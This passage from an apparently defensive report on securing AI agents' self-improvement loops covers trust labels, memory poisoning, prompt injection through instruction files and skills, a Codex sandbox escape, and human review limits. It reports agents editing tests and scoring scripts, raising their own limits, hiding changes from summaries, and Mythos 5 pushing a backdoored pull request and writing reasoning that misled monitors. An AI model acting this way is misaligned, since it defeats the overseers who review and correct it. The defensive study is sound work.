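A model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps, confirmed each theorem for a model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. For the third theorem, it covered all 3,270 states the system could reach. Louck also gives an argument, partly checked by machine and partly by hand, that the third result holds for any number of memories and sessions, but there is no complete proof yet. The second theorem shows only that this model is unsafe unless memories are labelled when they are written. A quite different design might be safe without that labelling.

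The most important rule is that anything derived from several sources inherits the lowest trust level among them. If an agent combines a staff manual with a stranger's web page, its summary is trusted only as much as the web page. Likewise, a trusted tool's output takes the lowest trust level of whatever went into the call, which closes the gap that made strict lineage fail. Xu and colleagues apply a similar rule to each claim separately, so one doubtful claim doesn't lower the trust of everything else in the same memory.

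Trust can rise by either of two routes:

- **Independent confirmation.** At least two trusted sources must support the specific value in question, such as the account to pay. They need separate identities, separate management and no shared source of data.
- **A fresh authorisation from the user.** It covers one action with its exact details and works once. If the details change afterwards, it no longer applies.

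Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources. No attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations reduced that to zero. When the two compromised sources shared an upstream supplier, 67% of attacks succeeded if the system only counted sources, but none did if it checked for the connection.

### What the 0% result means

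The main benchmark covered eight models from six companies:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the text | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's construction | 0% | 0% |

Two of the existing approaches did no better against laundered attacks than no defence. Every setup tested still allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. With Louck's construction, the user had to confirm a legitimate action once if it was based only on outside text.

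Louck built each comparison defence to represent a type, so their scores don't measure the published systems. The session-only defence treats stored memory as clean, so it was bound to fail here. The 0% for Louck's own defence follows almost directly from its design, because the gate is a fixed rule that reads labels and the benchmark supplied correct ones. A more informative test used Mem0, a commercial memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half the episodes without the defence and in none of 96 with it. The labels survived the rewriting because the platform kept them outside the text.

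The gate depends on correct channel labels. If the owner marks a feed of browser errors as a trusted tool, strangers gain the authority of a trusted tool even though the gate is working as designed. The record can also be incomplete when the labels are correct. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) argues that checking origin alone would accept a replayed message from the user, or a conversation with one of the user's messages missing. For example, if an engineer approves a change and then withdraws the approval, both messages are genuine, but an agent that sees only the first will wrongly conclude that the change is approved.

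Nobody has yet shown that the construction works for code changes. The gate can check where a payment's recipient came from because that is a single value, but a pull request may have forty edited lines, and it's rarely obvious which of them an outsider's text influenced. Louck leaves this kind of tracing to future work even for complicated tool calls. The guarantee also doesn't cover text that only biases an answer. In an improvement loop, the diagnosis is an answer, and a person may approve a change because of it.

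### From a log line to a proposed change

The failed search for "12 août" shows how an owner might use these labels in a loop anyway. The agents work as before, and the platform attaches a label to everything they produce:

| Item | What it contains | Origin label | What the label allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log line | A server error and the search text "12 août" | Time and status: server. Search text: anonymous visitor | An agent may investigate |
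| Report | "Date search fails on accented month names" | Anonymous visitor | An agent may investigate further |
| Ticket | "Make date search accept accented letters" | Anonymous visitor | An agent may draft a change in a sandbox |
| Proposed change | An edit to the date code and a new test | Anonymous visitor | The change waits for an engineer |
| Merged change | The same edit | Anonymous visitor; an engineer approved this exact version | The change runs on the live site |

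The engineer can see from the labels that the change began with text an unknown visitor typed. The visitor's label stays after the merge, because approval gives the change permission to run but doesn't alter its history. If an agent edits the code after the engineer approves it, the approval lapses and the engineer has to review the code again.

The platform has to write the label, as in the memory firewall from Xu and colleagues, so an agent's note in the pull request's description isn't enough. The label also needs a pointer to the original log line. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes instead of full copies, since copying everything gets expensive. A pointer is useless once the company deletes the log, so it should keep the few records that led to merged changes longer than the rest.

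Suppose the repair agent runs a test search with an accented month and the page fails. The failure is good evidence that the fault exists, but it can't clear the untrusted label, because the visitor's search led the agent to choose that test. An engineer who independently decides to run the test could clear the label, and so could a test that already ran every night. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal programming language for AI agents, applies the same logic. It includes an operation that marks untrusted data as trusted, but the operation has no effect if untrusted data caused the program to reach it, so a piece of text can't cause itself to be marked as trusted.

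### When almost every change has the same label

The main practical problem with labelling each change by its least trusted source is that nearly every change ends up with the lowest label. The cottage company wants its loop to fix what guests struggle with, so nearly every useful change will trace back to something a guest wrote. A gate that refuses such changes would stop the loop, and reviewers would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every pull request.

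Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation of agents sharing tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Some calls brought in sensitive information, and every agent that received it carried its label from then on. The simulation concerned secrecy, but a label for untrusted text spreads by the same rule.

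The layout of the system had some effect on how far the labels spread. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, passing messages through a central agent raised the share of labelled calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Keeping the sensitive tools with particular agents helped limit the spread. But the labels still spread under the best layout the researchers could define, and they concluded that a system also needs a controlled way to remove them.

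A system can pass a label on only when the labelled data affected the result. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a system that does this and agrees with full tracking in more than 85% of cases. The system marks far fewer items than full tracking, but it has the same weakness as MemLineage's weights, because someone has to judge which data influenced the result. An attack could easily fall among the cases where the two methods disagree.

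Endorsement is more promising for a loop. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that it lets a system treat chosen untrusted data as trusted for one defined purpose. The cottage company could accept a guest's search as enough reason to edit the date code, but not take the risky parts of the repair from it, such as the name of a new software package or the address of an outside service.

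Ouyang and Hou tested something close to this with payments, emails, files and web requests. They compared two gates on 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, and both blocked every attack. The gate that checked the whole context at once completed none of the legitimate work. The gate that checked each important detail separately completed 9 of the 13 tasks, sometimes by replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted source. The test was scripted, and a payment has far fewer important details than a code change. Still, the result suggests that checking where each sensitive detail came from is more useful than checking whether an outsider was involved, because an outsider is nearly always involved in a loop.

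Finer labels would help the approver too, because "outsider" covers an anonymous visitor, a guest with ten years of bookings and a web page the assistant read.

### Correct labels on false statements

A correct label records where a statement came from but not whether it is true. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested how much correct labels help when the attacker lies, using 120 questions about a user's past conversations, such as how many playlists the user had. For each question, a model wrote three ordinary-looking exchanges that gave a wrong answer, and Karunanidhi added them to the memory with the label "untrusted".

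These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the total, yet accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect injections on a standard test rejected none of the false memories.

The memory system, which Karunanidhi helped build, also used the labels when choosing which memories to show the model. It added points for trust to points for similarity to the question. An untrusted memory therefore beat a trusted one whenever its advantage in similarity exceeded

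(trust weight × 0.7) ÷ similarity weight

where 0.7 is the gap between the two trust scores. The original weights were 0.15 and 0.60, which gives 0.175. The false memories used the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so they won easily, and accuracy was 32%, hardly better than with no defence. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and cutting the similarity weight to 0.45 moved the limit to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 48%.

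The higher weight also kept out true answers that came from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi repeated the test with no false memories, but with the true answers arriving through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, and none of the memories containing a true answer reached the model. Karunanidhi describes this as a deliberately extreme case for a personal assistant, but it's close to normal for an improvement loop, because the genuine evidence of a fault usually comes from customers. A loop that simply preferred trusted sources would discard the customer reports it was built to use.

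An origin label is meant to limit what a statement can cause by itself, not to settle whether the statement is true. With Louck's construction, a false claim could still make an agent's answer wrong, but it couldn't authorise a payment. Karunanidhi accepts the need for labels that an attacker can't change and proposes adding a quota, which would cap the share of retrieved material that comes from untrusted sources without excluding them. Karunanidhi writes of the labels and quota that "only the pair is a defense", but nobody has tested them together because Karunanidhi hasn't built the quota. In a loop where nearly everything comes from outsiders, a cap on each account would make more sense than a cap on outsiders as a group.

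A quota stops false reports from crowding out true ones, but someone still has to find out which reports are true. The label helps by showing which claims need evidence from elsewhere. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests checking whether metrics, traces and logs agree, and warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. A single guest's request can affect all three, so the cottage company would do better to check a record that the guest can't write to. For the false complaint about a double cleaning fee, that record would be the payment provider's account of what the guest paid.

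## Limiting what the loop is allowed to change

Even with a correct origin label, a false report can convince an agent and then a person. The owner can limit the damage by deciding in advance which parts of the system the loop may change and who must approve each kind of change.

### Where an accepted change lasts

An accepted change can persist in at least eight places. Engineers already guard application code, but they may pay less attention to an agent's memory or to the tests, which influence every later change.

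| Where the change lasts | Why it matters | Who should approve it | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | It runs for every user | An engineer who knows that part of the code | Undo the commit, release again and correct any data the code altered |
| Build and release configuration | It runs at every build, often with powerful credentials | Two engineers, one of them responsible for releases | Bring back the old file, clear stored build files, rebuild and replace exposed credentials |
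| Dependencies | Outside code runs with the application's own access | Two engineers | Return to the last approved version, rebuild and replace any password the package could read |
| Agent instruction files | An agent loads them at the start of a session | The agent's owner and an engineer | Bring back the approved version, end open sessions and check what agents wrote under the bad one |
| Skills | Agents reuse them in later tasks | The agent's owner and an engineer | Replace every copy, then check the memory and settings the skill could have changed |
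| Memory | Agents rely on saved notes in later tasks | Nobody for labelled facts; the agent's owner for anything that tells an agent what to do | Delete the entry and everything derived from it |
| Permissions | They set the limits on what an agent can reach | An administrator who works outside the loop | Withdraw the permission and check what the agent did with it |
| Tests that judge later changes | A weakened test lets later faults through | Two engineers | Bring back the test and run it on everything merged since |

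Restoring a file doesn't undo everything the bad version did. For example, it can't take back a leaked password. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a rollback covers only the effects its designers planned for, so risky actions also need authorisation or spending limits beforehand. A compromise can also require work beyond a rollback. After attackers compromised TanStack, a common open-source library, OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had altered its own software, but it still replaced security certificates and told people to update its Mac apps (*Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, 2026).

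A person needs to approve dependencies even when their origin is well documented. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance, which is a signed record of where and how a package was built. Like the signature on the SolarWinds update, this record doesn't show that the code is safe.

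### Separating reading from writing

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to label new issues in Codex's own public repository. Anyone on GitHub could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent received the issue's text. In November 2026, two researchers at the security company Depi described how that text might lead to control over the publishing pipeline for the official Codex package, and wrote that they had gained that control (Worty and Madder, 2026, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*). Developers download the package millions of times a month from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code.

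A Russian news report, *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), gives a narrower account of what Depi demonstrated. According to the report, the researchers worked in their own test environment, where they got the agent to run commands, escaped its sandbox and obtained access tokens that the agent didn't hold. Depi did not publish a harmful version of Codex, but an attacker with those tokens might have tampered with files that a more trusted build reuses and eventually published one.

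OpenAI's public configuration used a stricter sandbox setting than the one Depi escaped, and GitHub had restricted one of the attack's later steps in June. So the full attack has not been shown to work against OpenAI's original settings, and Antipov reports no evidence that anyone infected the official package.

OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands, since labelling issues doesn't require them. A small program can send the model an issue and apply its answer only if it is on a fixed list of labels, so the worst direct result of planted text is a wrong label.

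An owner can divide larger jobs in a similar way. One agent reads the untrusted records and can write only a short report with fixed fields. A second agent works from that report and the code, without seeing the records. Its identity lets it open a pull request but not merge it. The agent that can write to the code therefore never sees planted text in its original form. The text can still reach it as a false diagnosis, as happened when Cursor acted on Seer's conclusion, so the report needs to keep the label showing that its content came from an outsider.

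Shared storage can defeat this separation. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for a repository, caches files to speed up later jobs. Jobs that an outsider could trigger used to be able to write to the main branch's cache, and a trusted job might later load those files. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change that lets such jobs read that cache but not write to it. A few of them lose the benefit of caching unless their owners move the step that saves files to a trusted job.

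In the same month, GitHub (2026) changed its standard step for fetching code. The new version blocks common setups in which a stranger's unreviewed code would run with the repository's token and secrets.

Code can also run before anyone merges it. *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) describes an attack in which two automated accounts at HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud systems, pushed harmful job definitions and test files without merging anything. An approval gate at the merge doesn't cover jobs that start as soon as an agent pushes code, so those jobs should have no access to live credentials.

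### Keeping the rules outside the loop

Some improvement loops edit the harness that controls later agents. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of such systems, argue that these edits need stricter control than ordinary repairs. They set out four rules:

- Try each change in a sandbox.
- Compare the result against a fixed set of regression tests, which check that earlier tasks still work.
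- Record the reason for the change in a form that someone can audit.
- Get a person's approval before activating any change to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or human review.

Human review belongs on that list because a loop that can edit its approval settings can remove every other protection. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) set a stricter limit in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*. They argue that a harness that can change "must never control its own permission boundaries, grading harness, or audit logs", and that an edited version must never give itself broader access than its predecessor had. Fu and colleagues allow an agent to propose a new permission rule, which is compatible with this limit if the agent can only suggest the rule and an administrator changes the setting in a system the agent can't reach.

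An agent may tamper with its evaluator without an attacker's help. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests or edited scoring scripts they had permission to change. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by keeping the model, the evaluator and the test procedure fixed. The model can propose edits only to parts of the harness that the researchers have declared editable.

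Written instructions are a weak way to enforce such limits. In one of Shah and Kathrotia's experiments, an agent's rules file included an instruction not to finish with an empty or untested change. The agent still finished without checking its work on six of 20 tasks from an unfamiliar code base, compared with three before the rule was added. It never did so when the harness enforced a similar rule in code. Shah's instruction not to carry out fixes worked better in the log tests, but not for every model. An owner who wants an agent to leave a file alone should remove the agent's permission to write to it.

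Checking each edit separately can miss damage that builds up. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that rejects any edit breaking a task the agent could already do. Five edits of the same kind passed this check but made the parts of the harness depend on one another in ways it didn't detect, and a sixth edit then caused a 14% drop in performance. An owner can also compare the current version with one from several weeks earlier. *HarnessX* keeps a version to roll back to for every edit.

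The platform can refuse to merge changes to the most important files until a second named person approves. These protected files should include the build configuration, the dependency list, agent instructions, skills, existing tests and the list of protected files itself. An agent's review shouldn't count as the second approval, because the same planted text could mislead both the agent that wrote the change and the one reviewing it. Two people can also make the same mistake if they read the same misleading description, so the second approver should check the original evidence.

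### Permissions that expire

An attack that begins elsewhere can use an old permission as its last step. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) describes how researchers uploaded a malicious image to forum software, got through OpenAI's login system, and then reached an internal code repository through a connected Codex account. The upload exploited ordinary software, but the access someone had given the coding agent determined how far the attack could go.

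A narrow permission covers one repository and one kind of action, and it expires when the task ends. Creating a new ability should not extend that permission, so an agent that writes a skill for issuing refunds, for example, should not gain the right to issue them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* makes this a general rule, alongside time limits and isolation. GitHub supports part of this approach by letting owners list who may start automated jobs and set cache access for each job.

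Expiry limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token. It does little against an agent that acts on planted text within minutes, so the permission also has to be narrow.

### What text in a memory file can do

Instruction and memory files need protection because agents may follow whatever is in them. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with Claude Code and Codex, using a workspace built for a fictional software engineer. The researchers put harmful text directly into the workspace's files. One file contained an instruction to write code that displayed a private key, another to install a package version with known flaws, and a third to recommend a particular credit card. The user then asked for ordinary help with programming or spending.

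The researchers ran ten trials for each model and goal. In a separate experiment, they had the agent work through three sessions and then checked whether the harmful text was still there.

| Model | Wrote code exposing the key | Installed the flawed package | Recommended the card | Average | Text remained after three sessions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 63% | 87% |
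| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 30% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 73% |

With ten trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The three goals also involved different files, so the columns don't show which kind of file is most dangerous.

In every trial, Opus refused to expose the key but left the injected instruction in place. In the credit card test, it flagged the instruction as suspicious and asked the user whether to delete it. That caution is reasonable, since an agent that freely deletes instructions could also do damage. But a weaker model might use the same file in the next session, so an agent's warning needs to reach someone who can remove the instruction.

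The agents' own work sometimes strengthened the attack. Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, because it found the code from the first session and followed it as an example. Cleaning the memory file would have left that example in the application code. GPT-5.2 never installed the flawed package, but it copied the instruction into the workspace's most trusted file. Blocking the agent from writing to that file would prevent this.

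Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory files using text from outside. This offers some reassurance, but they tried it only in preliminary work and reported no success rate. The finding also applies less well to a loop like Warp's, where an agent's job is to turn feedback into edits to skills. The PoisonedEvolution attack usually succeeded against systems of that kind.

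Harmful guidance doesn't always have a measurable effect. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted instruction files that discouraged defensive checks in code. They tested two coding agents on 36 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two Chinese models. The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, which was within the range of chance. Each agent did each task only once per condition, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

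General advice to write less careful code may be easier to ignore than an order to install a particular package. Both studies recommend reviewing changes to these files, and Santos de Moura and colleagues advise treating them like code.

### Approving one version of a skill

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks through skills into seven categories and 19 scenarios. In the persistence category, a skill may write harmful text into an agent's memory, or change a configuration file so that the agent runs a command or approves dangerous actions in advance. Removing the skill leaves both changes in place. The Miasma worm relied on similar configuration files.

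Li and colleagues suggest recording a checksum for each memory and configuration file, which reveals any later change. This adds little overhead and works with existing software. A stronger measure makes configuration files read-only during normal work and requires the user to confirm any edit. This adds an extra prompt for the few skills that have a good reason to change settings.

Their taxonomy also includes changes made after approval. When a user approves a skill, the approval usually covers any later changes to it. Tying approval to a checksum of the approved files would close this gap, but every update would then need a new approval. Li and colleagues propose asking the user again only when an update passes a set threshold. The threshold should depend on what new abilities the update gives the skill, because a short edit, like the flawed Linux patches, can be as harmful as a long one.

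A checksum doesn't cover material that a skill fetches from elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security built a skill that sent agents to a web page the researchers controlled, then added harmful instructions to the page after the skill passed review. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents without changing the skill's own files. A later scan found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. An improvement loop can avoid this by using only instructions stored in the owner's repository, although someone then has to update them by hand.

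### What the restrictions cost

Narrow limits don't necessarily make a loop much less capable. Shah and Kathrotia compared two ways of improving the same simple coding harness. One let an agent rewrite all four parts at once. The other changed one part at a time, tested each edit and capped how much text the model could process. The unrestricted harness solved 17 of 40 new tasks, and the restricted one solved 16 using about a tenth as many tokens. With a stronger model, the restricted harness solved 15 tasks and the unrestricted one solved 12.

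The restricted method also rejected an edit that would have raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18, while the unrestricted rewrite raised it to 28. Nobody was attacking the system, but the example shows why an owner shouldn't let the loop set its own limits.

No person approved edits in this experiment, so it didn't measure the effect of waiting for approval. *HarnessX* can require human approval for risky edits, but its tests didn't use that feature. Suppose the cottage company's loop opens 50 pull requests a month and five of them touch protected files. If a second engineer spends 20 minutes on each of those five, the rule adds less than two hours of work a month. The delay may matter more, since a fix an agent finishes at two in the morning has to wait until both engineers have time.

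Waiting can also be a security risk when a new version of a dependency fixes a known flaw, so the company might promise to review those updates the same day. If reading and writing are split between agents, the one that writes the fix may lack a detail it needs, such as the accented letter in the failed search for "12 août".

Taking away the operations agent's power to change server settings probably has the biggest drawback, since the site could stay down until an engineer wakes up. The company can keep some of the automation by allowing a few actions that are easy to reverse, such as restarting a service, provided that a fixed program does the restarts and limits how often they happen.

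### Permissions for one loop

To combine these controls, the cottage company could split its old repair agent into an investigator, which reads error reports, and a builder, which writes code. Each agent's access would end when its task finishes or after an hour, whichever comes first. Neither agent would be able to change permissions, approval settings, the list of protected files or the logs of its own actions.

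| Agent or program | What it can read | What it can do alone | What it can propose, and who approves | Automation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations agent | Request logs and server measurements | Ask a fixed program to restart a listed service, up to three times an hour | Server settings: the engineer on call | Some night-time faults wait for the engineer |
| Triage agent | Support tickets | File issues with the outsider's label; close duplicate tickets, which reopen if the guest replies | Nothing | Staff close all other tickets |
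| Investigator | Issues, browser error reports and code | Run tests on a copy of the site without live passwords or guests' data; fill in a report with fixed fields | Nothing | It can't repair the fault it finds |
| Builder | The investigator's report and the code | Push code to its own branch, where tests run without live passwords | Application code: one engineer. Dependencies, build files and existing tests: two engineers | Some fixes fail for lack of detail; changes to protected files wait longer |
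| Review agent | Session transcripts | Write a report | The assistant's prompt and skills: the support manager and an engineer | Improvements to the assistant wait for two people |
| Release program | Approved code and the record of who approved it | Release the exact version that people approved | Nothing | Any edit after approval needs a new approval |

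## What a human approver can and cannot see

Under the cottage company's new permissions, an engineer must approve every change to application code. Suppose the builder opens a pull request called "Fix duplicate cleaning fee". According to the description, the pricing code adds the fee in two places, so a guest could pay it twice, and the edit deletes one of the two additions. A new test books a weekend stay and confirms that the guest pays the fee once. All the older tests pass.

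The engineer reads the code and finds the fee in two places, as described. One is for stays of up to a week and the other is for longer stays, so no guest ever paid twice, but the check that chooses between them is in a file the pull request doesn't touch. Merging the change would stop the company from charging the fee on long stays, and the engineer has little reason to suspect this.

### Why a careful reviewer can approve a harmful change

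People more readily accept a change that does something they want. Willison, in *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability*, relays an example from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. A new contributor offered a search improvement that users had often requested but the maintainers had never found time to build. Other accounts pressed the maintainers to merge the change, which contained an SQL injection flaw. The flawed Linux patches in Wu and Lu's study also fixed real bugs.

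In an improvement loop, the agent argues for the change, so someone who plants a false report doesn't have to persuade the approver themselves. Training can also teach a model to write for whoever judges its work. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had led to the habit. Because Anthropic caught the habit, it isn't evidence that released models do the same. It's still a reason to read an agent's description of a change as an argument for it, which may omit the evidence against it.

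A pull request page also rarely includes the text that started the process. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed for a judgement. The engineer reviewing the cleaning fee has this problem. The page contains only what the agent selected as relevant, so reading it carefully leads the engineer to accept the agent's mistake.

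### A change left out of its own summary

*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how NVIDIA's AI Red Team tested whether an agent could make a change and leave it out of the description. The test used Codex and a small program with one dependency that the team had compromised.

A developer asked Codex to change a program's greeting. While Codex worked, one of the program's dependencies wrote its own version of the project's agent instruction file. Codex followed that file, adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving it out of the pull request's summary. The model that wrote the summary had also read planted text.

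The five-minute delay was visible in the edited lines. The modified program that NVIDIA published also still had the old greeting, so a reviewer checking for the requested change would have found it missing. NVIDIA didn't test human reviewers, but most people would probably notice the delay in a program this short. In a change to forty files, a reviewer is more likely to use the summary to decide where to look.

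NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much the attack added to the ordinary risk of a compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer could see the change in the edited lines. In reply, NVIDIA discussed the limits of manual review. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since the attacker must already be able to run code in the project.

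OpenAI's argument is sound regarding the attacker's access, but for the owner, the attack changes where the harmful code is. A malicious dependency normally does its damage from its own code, which is gone once the package is removed. Here the agent wrote the harmful line into the project itself, where it would remain after someone replaced the package.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

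The largest published figures on approval concern permission prompts, the requests a coding agent makes before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

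If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Recall, the share of harmful commands that a reviewer stops, is therefore more useful than the approval rate, and Anthropic measured it in an experiment.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

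These results probably don't carry over directly to pull requests. The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, and a prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. An engineer reviewing a pull request has set time aside and can read the surrounding code. But the dangerous commands in the experiment were obvious, whereas an attacker would disguise a harmful change. Anthropic published the figures to support making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

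Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. A plan is more like a pull request than an individual prompt is, because it covers a whole piece of work and arrives less often. But users may reject a plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Owners can still learn from the prompts. People tend to turn off an approval step that interrupts them too often. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The decline over a session is a reason to spread reviews out. The cottage company's 50 pull requests a month are manageable a few at a time, but an engineer who saves them for one afternoon might barely look at the last ones.

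A person may not act on a warning from an automated monitor, even when the warning is correct. In its August statement, Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. An owner could require the approver to record the evidence for each dismissal, since a brief comment such as "looks fine" can be written without much effort.

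When automated checks replace permission prompts, human review of pull requests becomes more important. Adobe and Nuro, for example, let Claude Code work with automated checks and have people review the finished pull requests. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users of its automated mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Reviewers therefore have more work to check, and their review may be the only time a person looks at any of it.

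### What people noticed in the Mythos 5 case

People stopped an AI agent's harmful change in July 2026, when Sinan Can Demir spotted a malicious pull request. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its account, *Incident Report* (2026), on 4 August. The institute was testing how well models could solve a simulated hacking challenge, and had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, confirms those conditions and reports that its model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

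The institute concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its assigned task. No outsider had injected instructions into it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits, but the agent sometimes overstepped those limits even with correct instructions.

SC Media reports that replies defending the change made Demir, a bystander, doubt his warning, and that he didn't realise an AI agent was writing them. He then ran the code in his own sandbox, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons and also confirmed that it contained malware.

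According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the pull request included a working bug fix, and its contents changed more than once after people challenged them. Approval of one version would therefore have been weak evidence that the next was safe.

UK AISI says human review and ordinary security practice prevented the worst outcomes, but that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The accounts don't show whether the maintainer would have caught the malware without Demir's warning.

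A private company's improvement loop has no outside observers to raise the alarm, but its reviewer has an easier job in one respect. Unlike the Mythos 5 agent, which argued back, an agent misled by a false report isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone, so its edits and test results may be open to inspection.

### When an explanation changes the verdict

Demir settled his doubts by running the code. An approver who had only the discussion might have accepted the explanations. Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers can be influenced in the same way. In the *SkillJack* study, the judge flagged fewer harmful skills when it could read their names and descriptions.

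A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic (2026) examined four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It studied three of them in depth, then tested new monitors on those three by having them read the model's written reasoning after the event. The monitors caught two incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat a real environment as simulated and to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

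*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported on simulated versions of the institute's test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and warned that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

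These experiments involve AI judges and unusual tasks, so they don't measure how much a description sways an engineer. They are still a reason for an owner to keep the agent's explanation separate from the evidence. An approver who needs the explanation to see why the change is safe hasn't checked the change independently.

### A barrier or a way to transfer blame

Resilient Cyber interprets the approval figures as an admission that the human in the loop isn't a meaningful safety control. If that is right, approval mostly shifts blame from the company to the person who approved the merge, who was working through a queue from summaries and had no practical way to check the facts.

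Human approvers can stop harmful changes. In the Mythos 5 case, people reviewed a harmful change and refused it despite pressure to accept it. None of the flawed patches in the Linux study got into the kernel either. But we can't calculate a success rate from a handful of cases, because nobody knows how many harmful changes people have approved without noticing.

The two sides partly describe different kinds of approval. Anthropic's testers had a line of text and a choice between yes and no, while Demir had the code, a safe place to run it and as much time as he wanted. Approval is a real barrier when the approver can stop the change and can get evidence that the agent didn't supply. Otherwise, approval adds little beyond someone to hold responsible. Jarmak's rule assigns responsibility only where control exists, which would excuse an approver who never had access to the original report.

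Jarmak also distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. Code can still run after an advisory review rejects it, whereas a rejection at an effective gate blocks the next step. An owner can check which kind they have by rejecting a harmless test change and then trying to release it.

### A procedure for reviewing a proposed change

Four steps give the approver more to work with than the pull request page. Applied to the cleaning fee, they might go like this:

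| Step | What the engineer does | What the engineer finds | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the origin | Opens the records behind the request | Three tickets from one guest account | A false report sent from many accounts |
| Compare the change with the problem | Reads the edited lines before the description | Every edit concerns the cleaning fee | A relevant fix that is harmful in combination with other code |
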